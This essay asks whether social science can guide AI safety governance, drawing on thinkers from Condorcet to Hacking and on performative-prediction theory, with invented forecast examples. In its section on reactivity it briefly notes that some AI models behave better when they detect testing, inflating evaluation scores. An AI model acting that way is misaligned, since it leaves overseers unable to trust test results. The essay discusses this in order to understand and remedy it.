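# Can Social Science Guide AI Safety Governance When Its Object Changes Under Study?

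## What did the Enlightenment hope for, and what does AI governance need?

AI safety governance is the set of rules, standards, tests and commitments by which governments and companies try to limit harm from artificial intelligence. Much of what rule-makers need to know is social rather than technical, such as how quickly the public will take up a new system or what a company will do when a law makes one kind of product expensive. Social science, the systematic study of how people and institutions behave, is the obvious place to look for answers. But firms, users, governments and AI systems all change while researchers study them, and sometimes because researchers study them, so a finding that was sound when a researcher made it can be wrong by the time an official acts on it.

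The idea that people might use knowledge of society to foresee its future, and govern by what they foresee, is far older than computers. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and politician of the Enlightenment, wrote its classic statement during the French Revolution.

### Condorcet's argument

Condorcet had little cause for optimism at the time. In the summer of 1793 he published, in instalments, a plan for a new science, "social mathematics", which would apply calculation to politics and morals (Feldman, 2005, *Condorcet et la mathématique sociale*). Two days after the second instalment appeared, the revolutionary authorities proscribed him for a pamphlet against their draft constitution. While in hiding he wrote a short history of human progress. He fled in March 1794 and was dead in his cell the day after his arrest.

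The last chapter, or "epoch", of Condorcet's *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, in Keith Michael Baker's 2004 translation, is about the future. Condorcet begins it by arguing that anyone who knows the laws of a phenomenon can predict it almost with certainty, and that anyone who doesn't can still predict it with high probability from past experience. Natural science rests on the single assumption that the laws of the universe are constant, whether or not anybody knows them. Condorcet saw no reason to exempt the human mind and human morals from this assumption, so he concluded that the history of humankind should support some picture of its future. He added a condition, which has held up better than the rest of the argument, that the philosopher may claim only as much certainty as "the number, consistency, and precision of his observations" can support.

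Condorcet then made forecasts in *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man* (English version, 1796). He expects inequality between nations to vanish, equality within each nation to grow, and human beings themselves to improve. He also expects the whole of the New World to become independent, and most of it did within about thirty years. He expects the religions of the East to collapse soon, which did not happen.

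Condorcet's practical proposals were more modest and more solid. He wanted to use existing mortality tables to set up common funds in which the savings of people who died early would support the old, the widowed and the orphaned, "setting chance against chance". He also argued that counting is necessary when the good and bad effects of a measure nearly balance, because people cannot tell at a glance which are greater.

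The insurance scheme depends only on death rates in a large population staying roughly the same, which they usually do. The grand forecast would work only if the whole course of history followed laws that a reader of history could extract, and the constancy of nature does not guarantee that. Condorcet had once been more cautious. In a 1772 letter to the Italian economist Pietro Verri, which Feldman quotes, he denied that the desire to buy and the desire to sell could be calculated at all.

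### Quetelet, Comte and the quarrel over regularities

Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer, supplied the numbers that Condorcet lacked. *Quetelet and the emergence of the behavioral sciences* (Jahoda, 2015) traces Quetelet's method to the astronomy of the day. Astronomers knew that single measurements of a star contain errors, and that the errors cancel out when many measurements are averaged. Quetelet treated differences between people like these measurement errors.

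Quetelet's results startled his readers. In *A Treatise on Man and the Development of His Faculties*, first published in 1835, he reported that French courts of assize dealt with about 7,000 to 8,000 accused people every year, and that the largest group was always between twenty-one and twenty-five years old. The number of murders hardly changed from year to year, and neither did the share committed with each kind of weapon, even though many murders arose from unplanned quarrels. He found that crime in France was steadier than deaths in Paris, and wrote that every age paid its tribute more regularly "to the jail than to the tomb".

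Quetelet invented the "average man" to describe such patterns, a person with the mean height, strength and propensity to crime of a nation. He called this person "a fictitious being" and meant it as a tool for seeing the whole. Somebody standing too close to a large circle sees only scattered points and has to step back to see the curve. But the curve gives no information about any one point. An insurance company with thousands of customers can use a mortality table, but not to predict when a particular customer will die.

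Critics accused Quetelet of fatalism, arguing that if the number of murders is fixed, laws and schools are useless. He replied that the same effects recur only "under the influence of the same causes", and that laws and education are among those causes, so a government that changes them will change the effects. Jahoda finds it unclear whether Quetelet meant "law" in the strict sense of physics or only a regularity tied to its setting. The *Treatise* leans towards the second meaning, since it allows that social laws change with their causes and gives the lengthening of the average life in Geneva as an example.

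Quetelet also recognized that all his predictions depended on society changing slowly. People can alter their own conduct, but the effects take a long time to spread through a society. If they were immediate, he conceded, prediction would be impossible and the past would hold no lessons for the future. Because causes change gradually, he thought conjectures a few years ahead were safe. That was a reasonable assumption about murder in 1830s France, where murderers presumably did not read his tables, but it is much less reasonable for a technology that its makers replace every few months.

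Auguste Comte, the French founder of positivism (the doctrine that science should seek laws connecting observed facts rather than ultimate causes), had the same ambition but a low opinion of Quetelet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Auguste Comte* gives his slogan as "From science comes prevision, from prevision comes action". Comte had called his planned science of society "social physics" since 1822, and Quetelet later used the name too. In an 1839 footnote in *Cours de philosophie positive*, Comte complained that a Belgian scholar had put the name on a book of, at most, simple statistics. The same volume introduced the word "sociology". Pardo-Guerra (2026), in *Machine Demons*, interprets the new word as Comte's way of distancing himself from Quetelet. Arnaud (1970), in *La «physique sociale» d'Auguste Comte*, is not convinced, because Comte also complained in the footnote that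 other writers had spoiled the term "positive philosophy", which he kept using.

Whatever the reason for the word, Comte and Quetelet did disagree. In *On the Positivistic Approach to Society*, Comte calls an observation with no link to a law "idle", and a social fact with no link to other social facts "a mere anecdote". For him, tables of crime were raw material for a science. His own central law was that human thought explains the world first by gods, then by abstract entities, and finally by scientific laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the notion of a law of history as problematic, and notes that Émile Durkheim, a founder of modern sociology, already felt obliged to drop that part of Comte's programme. Comte was right that regularities alone do not explain anything, but the theory he offered instead was weaker than Quetelet's tables.

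Pardo-Guerra points out that Comte's laws also described only which states of society accompany or follow which, not what causes them, so the quarrel is not one between correlation and causation. *Machine Demons* compares these laws to present-day machine learning, which also finds stable patterns in social data and leaves open why they hold.

Comte and Quetelet were rivals, but both thought social events could be predicted only under certain conditions. Comte held that nobody could foresee these events scientifically if a legislator could disturb them at will. This condition is awkward for a science that is supposed to guide legislators, and Comte's answer was that political action can modify society only within limits set by society's natural laws. Quetelet's answer was that a regularity holds as long as its causes do. This is easier to use, because it lets a government ask what will happen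 if a particular cause changes.

### Laws, trends, mechanisms and two kinds of prediction

A few distinctions that these writers tended to blur matter a good deal for policy, and road traffic illustrates all of them.

A law of society is a general statement about social life that holds across times and places and supports prediction. One possible example is that each extra car on a nearly full road slows the others, in any city. Scholars have long disputed whether any social statement is a law in the strict sense. A trend is a movement in one direction that may stop. For example, traffic on a road might grow every year for ten years, then stop growing when the factory at the end of the road closes. A mechanism is the chain of causes that produces a pattern. A traffic jam can form without an accident when one driver brakes, the driver behind reacts late and brakes harder, and the slowing spreads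 back through the line of cars.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, such as that the drive to work will take forty minutes tomorrow. A conditional prediction is a claim about what would happen if somebody did something, such as that the drive would take an hour if the council closed a lane. A commuter who keeps good records of past drives can make excellent forecasts and still have no idea what a lane closure would do, because every recorded drive was on a road with all its lanes open. Knowing the mechanism behind the drive times helps because it gives some grounds for reasoning about conditions that nobody has recorded yet.

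Quetelet described a real case of this confusion. Some writers of his time had noticed that the provinces with the most crime sent the most children to school, and concluded that schooling causes crime. The pattern might have worked as a forecast, since one could have guessed from a province's high school attendance that it also had a lot of crime. But as a conditional prediction, it would have implied that the government could reduce crime by closing schools. Quetelet thought such writers fixed on one cause and never listed the others.

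Evidence for conditional predictions is also harder to get. Comte thought deliberate experiments on society were impossible, because a change to one part affects all the rest, so the experimenter can isolate nothing. He proposed studying revolutions and other disturbances instead, as physicians learn about the healthy body from disease. Later social scientists have run many experiments that Comte would have ruled out, but mostly on individuals, firms or villages rather than whole countries, which have no identical copies to serve as controls when testing a law.

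### What AI safety governance has to know

AI safety governance uses a range of tools, all of which depend on facts about people and organisations as well as machines. A rule may require developers to report serious accidents. A standard may set out how to protect a model from theft. Testers may check before release whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and a company may publicly promise to hold back any model that crosses a stated danger threshold.

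One such fact is how fast AI will spread. Adoption is one user's or firm's decision to use a technology, and diffusion is the technology's spread through a society. A regulator can watch for a while if it expects slow diffusion, but not if it expects most hospitals to use a system within a year. How fast a technology diffuses is largely a matter of forecasting, although rules can also speed diffusion up or slow it down.

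How firms will respond to a rule is a conditional question about what they would do if the rule were adopted. They may comply, redesign the product so that the rule no longer covers it, or move the work to another country. The rule's value depends on how common each response is.

It is also hard to predict what harms will follow, and Nelson (2026) gives several reasons in *Field Theory*, an essay on AI as an object of social science. AI systems produce outputs that their developers did not anticipate. Their effects cross from one part of life to another, as when a credit score affects housing and employment as well as loans. Outsiders often cannot examine the systems, which Nelson attributes largely to commercial choices rather than to the technology itself. Nelson also cites economists who find that AI's effects on jobs and inequality depend on how people decide to design and deploy it.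 If they are right, a forecast that treats those effects as fixed leaves out the choices that policy could change.

Finally, governments need to know whether a measure works. That means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. A year without a disaster after a new safety law is weak evidence that the law works if the year would have been quiet anyway.

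Nelson warns that social scientists who wait to answer these questions until AI systems are entrenched will be left to document the consequences. But the systems and their users' habits are least settled in a technology's early years.

### Drift, reactivity and reflexivity

The object of study can change in several ways, and it is worth keeping them apart because they have different causes.

Drift is change that would have happened without the study. For example, a team measures how much an AI assistant speeds up programmers, as one well-known trial did, but by the time the paper appears, the programmers are using a newer assistant.

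Reactivity is a change in behaviour that occurs because the subject is being observed or tested. Workers change their behaviour when the manager walks past, and some AI models can similarly behave better when they detect that they are being tested than they do in ordinary use.

Reflexivity is a change in behaviour in response to a published finding, forecast or rule. For example, if a law puts extra duties on developers who train models with more than a certain amount of computing power, a developer may use slightly less for its next model.

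These problems need different remedies. Researchers can address drift by dating their findings, repeating the measurements and estimating how quickly the results go out of date. They can reduce reactivity by making the observation harder to notice or the test more like ordinary use. Neither approach helps much with reflexivity, where people respond to the publication itself, so researchers have to predict that response and build it into the forecast or the rule. Using the wrong remedy can make a bad result look more reliable. For example, if a model detects that it is being tested, a regulator who repeats the test every month will keep getting the same inflated score.

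We can rarely tell from the data which kind of change has occurred. Suppose the number of AI accidents reported to a regulator falls by half in a year. Newer systems may fail less often, which would be drift, and good news. Staff may have taken more care while inspectors were in the building, in which case the improvement may end when the inspectors leave. Or the regulator may have published a ranking of companies by number of accidents, and the companies may have responded by counting fewer events as accidents, which would leave people no safer than before.

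## Are there laws of society to discover?

A regulator who knew the laws governing how companies report accidents could explain why the number of reports had halved and predict how the next rule would change it. Condorcet thought such laws existed and people only had to look for them. The best-known arguments against him come from the philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that much of the human future is unpredictable no matter how good the data become. Both arguments prove less than they first seem to, and how much they do prove matters for policy.

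### Popper on the growth of knowledge

Popper, who was born in Vienna and taught in London, attacked what he called historicism, the doctrine that social science should find the laws or rhythms of history and use them to predict its course. His main target was Marx, though he also counted Plato, Comte and the English philosopher John Stuart Mill among the historicists. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* he compressed his case into five steps, which McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out and tests. In outline:

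1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical science of history to match theoretical physics.
5. So historicism aims at something impossible.

It is hard to deny that knowledge influences history. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation based on the population and food supply of his day. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food.

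The claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge rests on the point that we cannot know today what we will only find out tomorrow. Popper thought he could also prove it formally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* states his conclusion as the claim that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. But this limit covers only the content of a discovery. A health ministry can make a decent guess at how many new drugs will come up for approval next year, even though nobody can describe the drug that a laboratory will discover in ten years. The limit also applies only to a predictor's *own* results. A company at the front of its field already knows some of what its competitors will learn next year, so an official who can see that company's unreleased work can predict a good deal about the rest of the industry.

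Popper moves too quickly from there to history as a whole. Knowledge strongly influences history, but it influences some parts much more than others. No invention is likely to make much difference to how many people turn sixty-five in 2040. The review essay *Historical Laws* called Popper's announcement that historicism had collapsed "somehow premature". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Richard Hudelson argued that Popper never showed that laws of social development cannot exist. This seems right. For example, there could be a law about how societies adopt new tools that holds whatever the tools turn out to be, and Popper's argument would not rule it out.

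The argument does rule out confident long-range prophecy, above all about inventions and whatever depends on them. Popper explained why astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead when nobody can do the same for revolutions. Long-range prophecy requires a system that is isolated, repetitive and unchanging in its workings, as the solar system is. The AI industry has none of these properties, so a claim that AI will have abolished most office work by 2045 is a prophecy in Popper's sense. He also held that anyone who wants to rely on a trend has to find out what keeps it going.

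Popper conceded in the same preface that conditional predictions are still possible. He liked to phrase them as prohibitions. Knowt's *Popper 1944*, a set of study notes on one of his essays, lists several, including that a government cannot introduce agricultural tariffs and lower the cost of living at the same time. Elsewhere he argued that a black market will develop if goods are scarce, the state controls their prices and nobody effectively punishes offenders. Governments can use such predictions to anticipate a measure's drawbacks and the reactions it will provoke. By the same reasoning, a ban on exporting AI chips will lead to smuggling if foreign demand is high and customs checks are weak.

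But Popper's prohibitions can be wrong. One was that a country cannot have full employment without inflation. In 2019 American unemployment was at its lowest for about fifty years, and inflation stayed around 2 per cent. Conditional predictions are the right kind of claim for policymakers to ask for, but someone still has to test each one.

### MacIntyre on the expertise of officials

MacIntyre, a Scottish-born moral philosopher, aimed at a different target in *After Virtue* (1981). He had worked with executives from the electric power industry a few years before, as Beadle and Moore (2006), in *MacIntyre on Virtue and Organisation*, recount, and he doubted that managers and civil servants know what they claim to know. His argument runs roughly as follows:

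1. Managers and officials justify their power by claiming that they can bring about the social results they aim at.
2. To do that, they would need law-like generalisations that predict what each possible policy would do.
3. Social science has found no such generalisations, and permanent features of human life stand in the way of finding them.
4. So managers and officials lack the expertise that is supposed to justify their power.

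MacIntyre's first evidence for the third premise was a study of economic forecasts made for the OECD, an organisation of rich countries, from 1967 onwards. The forecasts were less accurate than assuming that growth would match its average over the previous ten years.

He then named four sources of unpredictability. One is that people cannot predict a radically new idea, because describing it in advance means already having it. His example, borrowed from Popper, is a Stone Age man who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel, and invents it himself by explaining what it is. A flying machine doesn't count as radically new, because anyone who knows about birds and machines can combine the two ideas.

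People also cannot predict their own choices before they make them. An observer has a similar problem, because the observer's own undecided choices may affect the person under observation. A minister who wants to know what an AI company will do next year is in this position if the company is waiting to see what the minister does.

Strategy is another source of unpredictability. Rivals try to predict each other while staying unpredictable themselves, and they have reasons to spread false information, which misleads scholars as well as opponents. They may also be playing several games at once. MacIntyre imagines wage talks in which some union leaders are about to retire and hope for jobs with the employer or the government. The last source is accident. According to MacIntyre, Napoleon had a cold at Waterloo and delegated command to Marshal Ney, who sent in the Imperial Guard two hours too late.

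MacIntyre added in 1981 that computers able to simulate a wide range of human behaviour would be unpredictable in all four ways, even if engineers could explain every electrical impulse inside them. His thought experiment now bears on AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps, often among other agents. If he is right, a regulator with full access to an agent's code may still be unable to predict how it will act around other agents.

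One of MacIntyre's supporting arguments fails. He thought logic guaranteed that the future of mathematics is unpredictable, because Alonzo Church had proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof. But the forecasting program MacIntyre imagined only has to identify *some* of the statements that mathematicians will prove within ten years, which Church's theorem does not rule out.

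The four sources of unpredictability are real, but MacIntyre agreed that they leave much of social life predictable. People keep to timetables, suicide rates and voting habits show statistical regularities, and class largely determined schooling in nineteenth-century Britain. But he denied that such generalisations are laws, because scholars keep using them despite known counter-examples and cannot say exactly where they apply. One of his cases is the thesis that revolutions come when rising expectations meet a sudden setback. A critic offered the Russian revolution of 1917 and the Chinese revolution of 1949 as refutations, but scholars kept using the thesis. MacIntyre did not blame them, because he thought generalisations about people could hold at best "characteristically and for the most part".

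The second premise is the weak point, because competence does not always require laws. A city that puts a speed camera on a dangerous road can expect slower driving there without knowing anything that holds for all drivers. MacIntyre anticipated this reply and said that he did not object to officials who make modest claims, but that such claims could never justify the amount of power officials hold. Beadle and Moore summarise his conclusion as the view that managerial control over social outcomes is a myth that hides manipulation behind talk of effectiveness.

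The disagreement is about how much power a given amount of knowledge justifies. MacIntyre's argument suggests that an agency that can show it finds dangerous faults in AI models has a good claim to inspect them, but a much weaker claim to redesign the labour market around a forecast of what the models will do. Nor can a government avoid the problem by making companies more predictable. MacIntyre cites studies which found that organisations that adapt well keep redefining their staff's tasks and allow knowledge to be held anywhere in the network. A laboratory controlled so tightly that officials always knew its next move would probably handle surprises badly, including dangerous ones.

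MacIntyre had once gone further, arguing in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) that scientific explanation requires a kind of predictability that social events lack, so attempts to explain them scientifically must fail. In *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, Morrison (1972) pointed out that this view would make social science impossible, and rejected it. By 1981 MacIntyre was insisting that people can often explain afterwards what nobody could have predicted. In *A Response to MacIntyre*, the philosopher Charles Taylor (1972) agreed with much of MacIntyre's paper but thought unpredictability was a symptom of how people interpret themselves. Many human events are hard to predict because those interpretations are part of what makes the events what they are. For example, a hundred workers staying at home are on strike only if they think of it as a strike.

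### People who respond to their own classification

The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking turned this thought into an account of how categories work. He distinguished indifferent kinds from interactive kinds. Mass and quarks are indifferent, because a quark does not change when a physicist calls it a quark. An interactive kind is a category whose members change because they are so classified. The change takes place in steps, which Hacking called the looping effect:

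1. Experts define a kind of person and describe how such people behave.
2. The people so described, or those around them, learn of the description and act differently because of it.
3. The old description no longer fits, so the experts revise it.
4. The revised description reaches the people in turn.

Hacking's best-known case is multiple personality, a diagnosis that spread in the United States from the 1970s. Early patients typically had two or three personalities. Within about a decade, by Hacking's account, the average was seventeen, and clinicians had come to expect large numbers. A psychiatrist who had measured the early patients accurately would by then have had findings about a kind of patient that hardly existed.

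The anthropologist Mary Douglas objected that microbes also change in response to what people do to them, since bacteria evolve resistance to drugs. Hacking replied that bacteria do not react to an *idea* of themselves. The distinction is fair, but it may not matter to a statistician, since either kind of change can make a forecast wrong.

A more serious limit is that loops differ in speed and direction. Some categories, such as people who have had a stroke, barely loop at all. In others, people grow more like the description, which makes the category easier to predict, at least for a while. Hacking shows that generalisations about people can go out of date because researchers made them, but he doesn't show that none will last long enough to be useful. His work suggests that if a government starts counting people who are "dependent" on AI companions, it should expect the label to change who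 seeks help and what they report, and it should check every few years that the word still describes the same sort of person. Pardo-Guerra makes a related point about place, noting that the British and American censuses code race and ethnicity in fundamentally different ways.

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens generalised the idea under the name "double hermeneutic", hermeneutics being the study of interpretation. Social scientists interpret a world that its members have already interpreted, and the scientists' concepts then pass back into that world and change it. Someone thinking of getting married today probably knows roughly how common divorce is, thanks to demographers, and may sign a prenuptial agreement because of it. On Giddens's view, an adviser who reports a regularity should also say what people must keep believing for it to continue.

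### Tendencies, laws with exceptions, mechanisms and capacities

Popper and MacIntyre both compared social science with physics, and several of their critics reply that their picture of physics was too tidy. *Comments on MacIntyre* (2013) defends natural science as a good model for studying the mess of social life, but suggests that scientific explanation is not quite what philosophers have thought. Other philosophers have described what a less tidy kind of social knowledge would be like. Their proposals lead to different advice for, say, a government considering a law that would require AI companies to report serious accidents.

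Mill gave the oldest answer. Salmon explains in *Explanation in the Social Sciences* that Mill thought people's thoughts and feelings cause their actions, so researchers can study those causes with the same methods of inference they use for causes in nature. Mill compared the study of human nature to the study of tides. Astronomers know how the moon and sun pull on the sea, but the wind and the shape of the coast also affect the water at a given harbour, so their predictions are roughly right but never exact. Laws of society would therefore be laws of tendency, which state what a cause contributes even when other causes outweigh it. Mill thought that knowledge too poor for prediction could still be very valuable for guidance. An adviser who followed Mill would tell the government that fines for failing to report tend to increase reporting and that bad publicity tends to reduce it, but would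 probably decline to predict their combined effect.

The worry is that nobody could show such an adviser to be wrong. If reports fall after the fines come in, the adviser can blame some other cause. The American philosopher Harold Kincaid has the best reply. He defends social laws that hold "other things equal", and argues that physics contains them too. The law of gravity gives the force on a falling leaf but not the leaf's path, because the air also pushes it about. Kincaid's main point is that researchers can test the exceptions. They can name the disturbing factor, check whether it was present where the law failed and absent where it held, and see whether the law fits better as the disturbance gets smaller. Economists have done a good deal of this testing for supply and demand.

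The philosopher John Roberts, arguing the other side, denied that any statement hedged in this way is a law. Whether such statements are called laws matters little for policy. Kincaid's tests partly answer MacIntyre's complaint that nobody can say where social generalisations apply, because each exception that researchers explain helps to show where a generalisation holds and where it doesn't. An adviser following Kincaid's approach could estimate for the government how much reporting would rise, based on what happened in other industries after similar fines, and list conditions under which it did not rise.

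Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, was less hopeful. He proposed that social scientists mostly give up on laws and collect mechanisms instead. He used "mechanism" in a narrow sense, to mean a common and recognisable causal pattern that sets in under conditions nobody fully knows, or has effects nobody can determine in advance. For example, some children of alcoholics drink heavily because they copy their parents, while others never drink because they are repelled by what they saw. Either pattern can explain a particular child's behaviour afterwards, but neither allows anyone to predict it.

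Elster's approach has a weakness, since someone with a mechanism for every outcome can explain anything, but it helps lawmakers prepare. An adviser who followed Elster would warn that companies afraid of blame may hide accidents, and that companies afraid of fines may report every trivial fault and overwhelm the regulator. Since the adviser cannot tell which reaction will dominate, the law should provide for both.

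Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of physics and economics, starts from what she calls capacities, which are stable powers to contribute to some effect. A thing carries its capacities from one situation to another, even where something else masks them. One of her examples is the contraceptive pill, which can cause blood clots but also prevents pregnancy, which can cause them too. Taking the pill could therefore be statistically associated with more clots or with fewer, depending on how many of the women not taking it become pregnant, even though the pill's own power to cause clots stays the same.

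Cartwright argues that capacities produce dependable regularities only inside a suitable arrangement, much as a battery lights a bulb only in a complete circuit. An adviser who followed her would therefore spend less time on whether reporting rules have worked and more on what they needed to work. American pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially since 1976. Their reports go to NASA, which cannot punish them, and pilots who report promptly get some protection from penalties. Pilots also have an unusually strong interest in safe aircraft because they fly in them. A government that copied the reporting form into AI law but left out the neutral recipient and the protection could not expect the same result.

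Of these views, Cartwright's seems the most useful when a government wants to borrow a measure from another field, because it draws attention to what the new setting lacks. Kincaid's is better where many comparable cases exist. AI still has few, so advisers will often have to rely on Mill's tendencies and Elster's lists.

### Does machine learning revive the old hope?

All of these philosophers formed their views before researchers could train large models on the records of whole populations. Machine learning can find patterns in data without anyone having to propose them first, and some social scientists hope that with enough data it will find what earlier methods could not.

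Pardo-Guerra argues that this hope confuses two old ambitions. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a being that could calculate the whole future because it knew the position of every particle and all the forces acting on them. Comte had the more modest aim of finding regularities. On Pardo-Guerra's account, machine learning finds only regularities, but enthusiasts describe them as if they gave Laplace's kind of foresight. When a model predicts imprisonment rates from the characteristics of neighbourhoods, it describes a pattern, and readers add the idea of a force behind it. These patterns fall short even of Comte's aim. Like Quetelet's average man, they are stable and repeatable but explain nothing until somebody adds a theory.

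Pardo-Guerra argues that more data will not solve this, for reasons that go beyond cause and correlation. One reason, which comes from Hacking, is that a training set fixes categories that go on changing. Another is that data reflect how people made them. People decide what the problem is, which data to collect and how to label them, and a model learns by comparing its answers with those labels. If the label is "professional fit", the model learns one group's opinion of who looks professional. A billion social media posts come from more varied and more obscure circumstances than a thousand, so this problem grows with the data. Pardo-Guerra also argues that a pattern becomes knowledge only when a community of researchers judges what it means. This last point matters least for policy, because a ministry can check a model's forecasts of hospital admissions against actual admissions without deciding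 whether the forecasts count as knowledge.

Pardo-Guerra does not dismiss the methods, but he thinks a real break with earlier social science would require new concepts that arise from the computation itself, research communities able to judge the results on their own terms, and theories that connect the patterns to mechanisms. He thinks none of these is in place yet.

The sociologist Matthew Salganik, a defender of computational social science whom Pardo-Guerra quotes, wrote in 2023 that failed forecasts should lead researchers to work harder at measuring "our ability — and inability — to predict the future". On this view, some outcomes are more unpredictable than others, and philosophical argument alone cannot establish how unpredictable each one is. In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre had similarly wanted social scientists to keep careful records of their errors, which he guessed would not be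 random.

Another answer is that many decisions need only a forecast. In *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer compared such decisions to carrying an umbrella, which requires only a forecast of rain. They contrasted them with paying for a rain dance, which makes sense only if dancing causes rain. Similarly, an agency choosing which AI companies to inspect needs to know where accidents are likely and can study the causes later, at least until the companies learn what attracts inspectors.

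The most direct reply to Pardo-Guerra is that whether a pattern is causal depends on where the data came from much more than on the algorithm. A model trained on records of ordinary life will find associations, but the same model trained on data from a randomised experiment can estimate what a measure does and whom it affects most. *Integrating Explanation and Prediction in Computational Social Science* (Jake Hofman, Duncan Watts and colleagues, 2021) calls for more work that combines the two, by testing causal models on how well they predict outcomes when conditions change. Such work would fall far short of the prediction Laplace imagined, but it would yield the conditional predictions a rule-maker needs. The experiments are hard to run because a government usually has only one AI industry on which to test a licensing law.

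## Can a forecast be right if people react to it?

A government has only one AI industry, and it has to publish its forecasts where that industry can read them. Suppose a safety agency announces a 40 per cent chance of a serious AI accident next year. Companies may test their systems more carefully, which makes the accident less likely and the agency look alarmist. Or each company may decide that its rivals have become reckless and cut its own testing to keep up, which makes the accident more likely. Either way, the announcement affects what happens. Economists and sociologists have argued since the 1920s about whether such a forecast can be accurate except by luck.

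### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

The sociologist Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors, and they queue to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, so the withdrawals ruin it. Merton's term "self-fulfilling prophecy" means a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. Afterwards, the people who believed the rumour can point to the collapse as proof that they were right.

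Merton's main subject was racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers broke strikes. With few other jobs open to them, many of the excluded workers did take strikers' jobs. Merton had some evidence that the exclusion caused the strikebreaking, because strikebreaking by Black workers had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit them. He invented the bank story, so it provides no such evidence.

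A footnote in the same essay mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that changes behaviour and so fails to come true. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, repeats a standard example from the philosopher Roger Buck. An economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Farmers believe the forecast and plant something else, so the glut never arrives and the price may even rise.

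Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian economist who later helped to found game theory, argued in a 1928 book that any public economic forecast with enough authority to attract attention would prove false, because businesses would change what they did in response. He thought forecasters could not solve this by allowing for the reaction, because readers could anticipate that adjustment and react to it too. Morgenstern compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Professor Moriarty by train. Holmes can ride to Dover or get off early, but Moriarty can foresee either plan, Holmes can foresee that, and the reasoning never reaches a last step.

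Forecasters of the time had the same worry. The Harvard Economic Service sold monthly reports on the state of business. In the summer of 1929, as the Harvard economist W. L. Crum later told it, a statistical assistant saw that the service's charts pointed to a sharp downturn. Crum saw no reason for one in current business conditions, and he feared that a gloomy forecast from such an influential source would do damage, so he left it out of the report. The stock market crashed that October anyway, and nobody can know what effect publishing the forecast would have had.

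Morgenstern's argument shows that a public forecast changes the outcome, but not that the changed outcome must differ from the forecast. A forecaster might be able to find a forecast that comes true once people have reacted to it.

### The answer of 1954

Two papers from 1954 filled the gap. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, wrote about election polls, which can draw voters towards the leader (a bandwagon effect) or towards the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect). Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices. They distinguished private predictions, which the forecaster keeps secret, from public ones. They assumed that the forecaster could already make perfect private predictions, including of how people would react to any published figure.

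Write p for the published figure and R(p) for the outcome that follows its publication. The forecast is accurate if p = R(p), and mathematicians call such a p a fixed point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version of the proof that one exists:

1. Draw a square with the published figure along the bottom, from 0 to 1, and the outcome up the side, also from 0 to 1.
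2. Draw the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Every accurate forecast lies on it.
3. Mark the outcome that would follow a forecast of 0. It lies on the left edge, so it cannot be below the diagonal.
4. Mark the outcome that would follow a forecast of 1. It lies on the right edge, so it cannot be above the diagonal.
5. Join the two marks without lifting the pencil or leaving the square. The line has to touch the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at that point comes true.

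Not lifting the pencil corresponds to continuity, which means a tiny change in the forecast produces only a tiny change in the outcome. For forecasts of several quantities at once, a theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer likewise shows that at least one forecast matches the outcome it produces.

This refutes Morgenstern's claim that public forecasts must fail, but it gives a forecaster little practical help. The proof doesn't locate the fixed point, and there may be several. It also relies on the very strong assumption of perfect private prediction. Economists who accepted the method also found limits. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

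### Three invented cases

In a hypothetical example, suppose an agency publishes p, its estimate of the chance of a serious AI incident next year, and let y be the actual chance once everyone has reacted to that estimate.

Suppose first that people become steadily more careful as the forecast gets worse, so that a forecast of p makes the actual chance y = 0.6 − 0.5p. An agency that ignored reactions would publish 0.6, the chance when nobody is worried, and the actual chance would fall to 0.3. If it then published 0.3, people would relax and the chance would rise to 0.45. Further revisions would give 0.375 and about 0.41, eventually settling at 0.4, because each error is half the size of the one before. Solving p = 0.6 − 0.5p gives the same answer. The revisions settle only because each extra point on the forecast takes less than a point off the risk. If it took off more than a point, every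 correction would overshoot by more than the last, even though an accurate forecast would still exist.

In this example, an exaggerated forecast would be safer than the accurate one, because announcing that an incident is certain would cut its chance to 0.1. People might believe an agency that did this for a year or two, but after several years without an incident they would stop, and the formula would no longer describe how they react.

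Suppose a law makes companies halt their riskiest work whenever the official forecast, p, reaches 0.5. The chance of an incident is 0.8 if p is below 0.5, and 0.1 otherwise. Every forecast below 0.5 is too low, and every forecast of 0.5 or more is too high. No forecast is accurate, because the chance of an incident drops abruptly at 0.5 instead of falling continuously as p rises.

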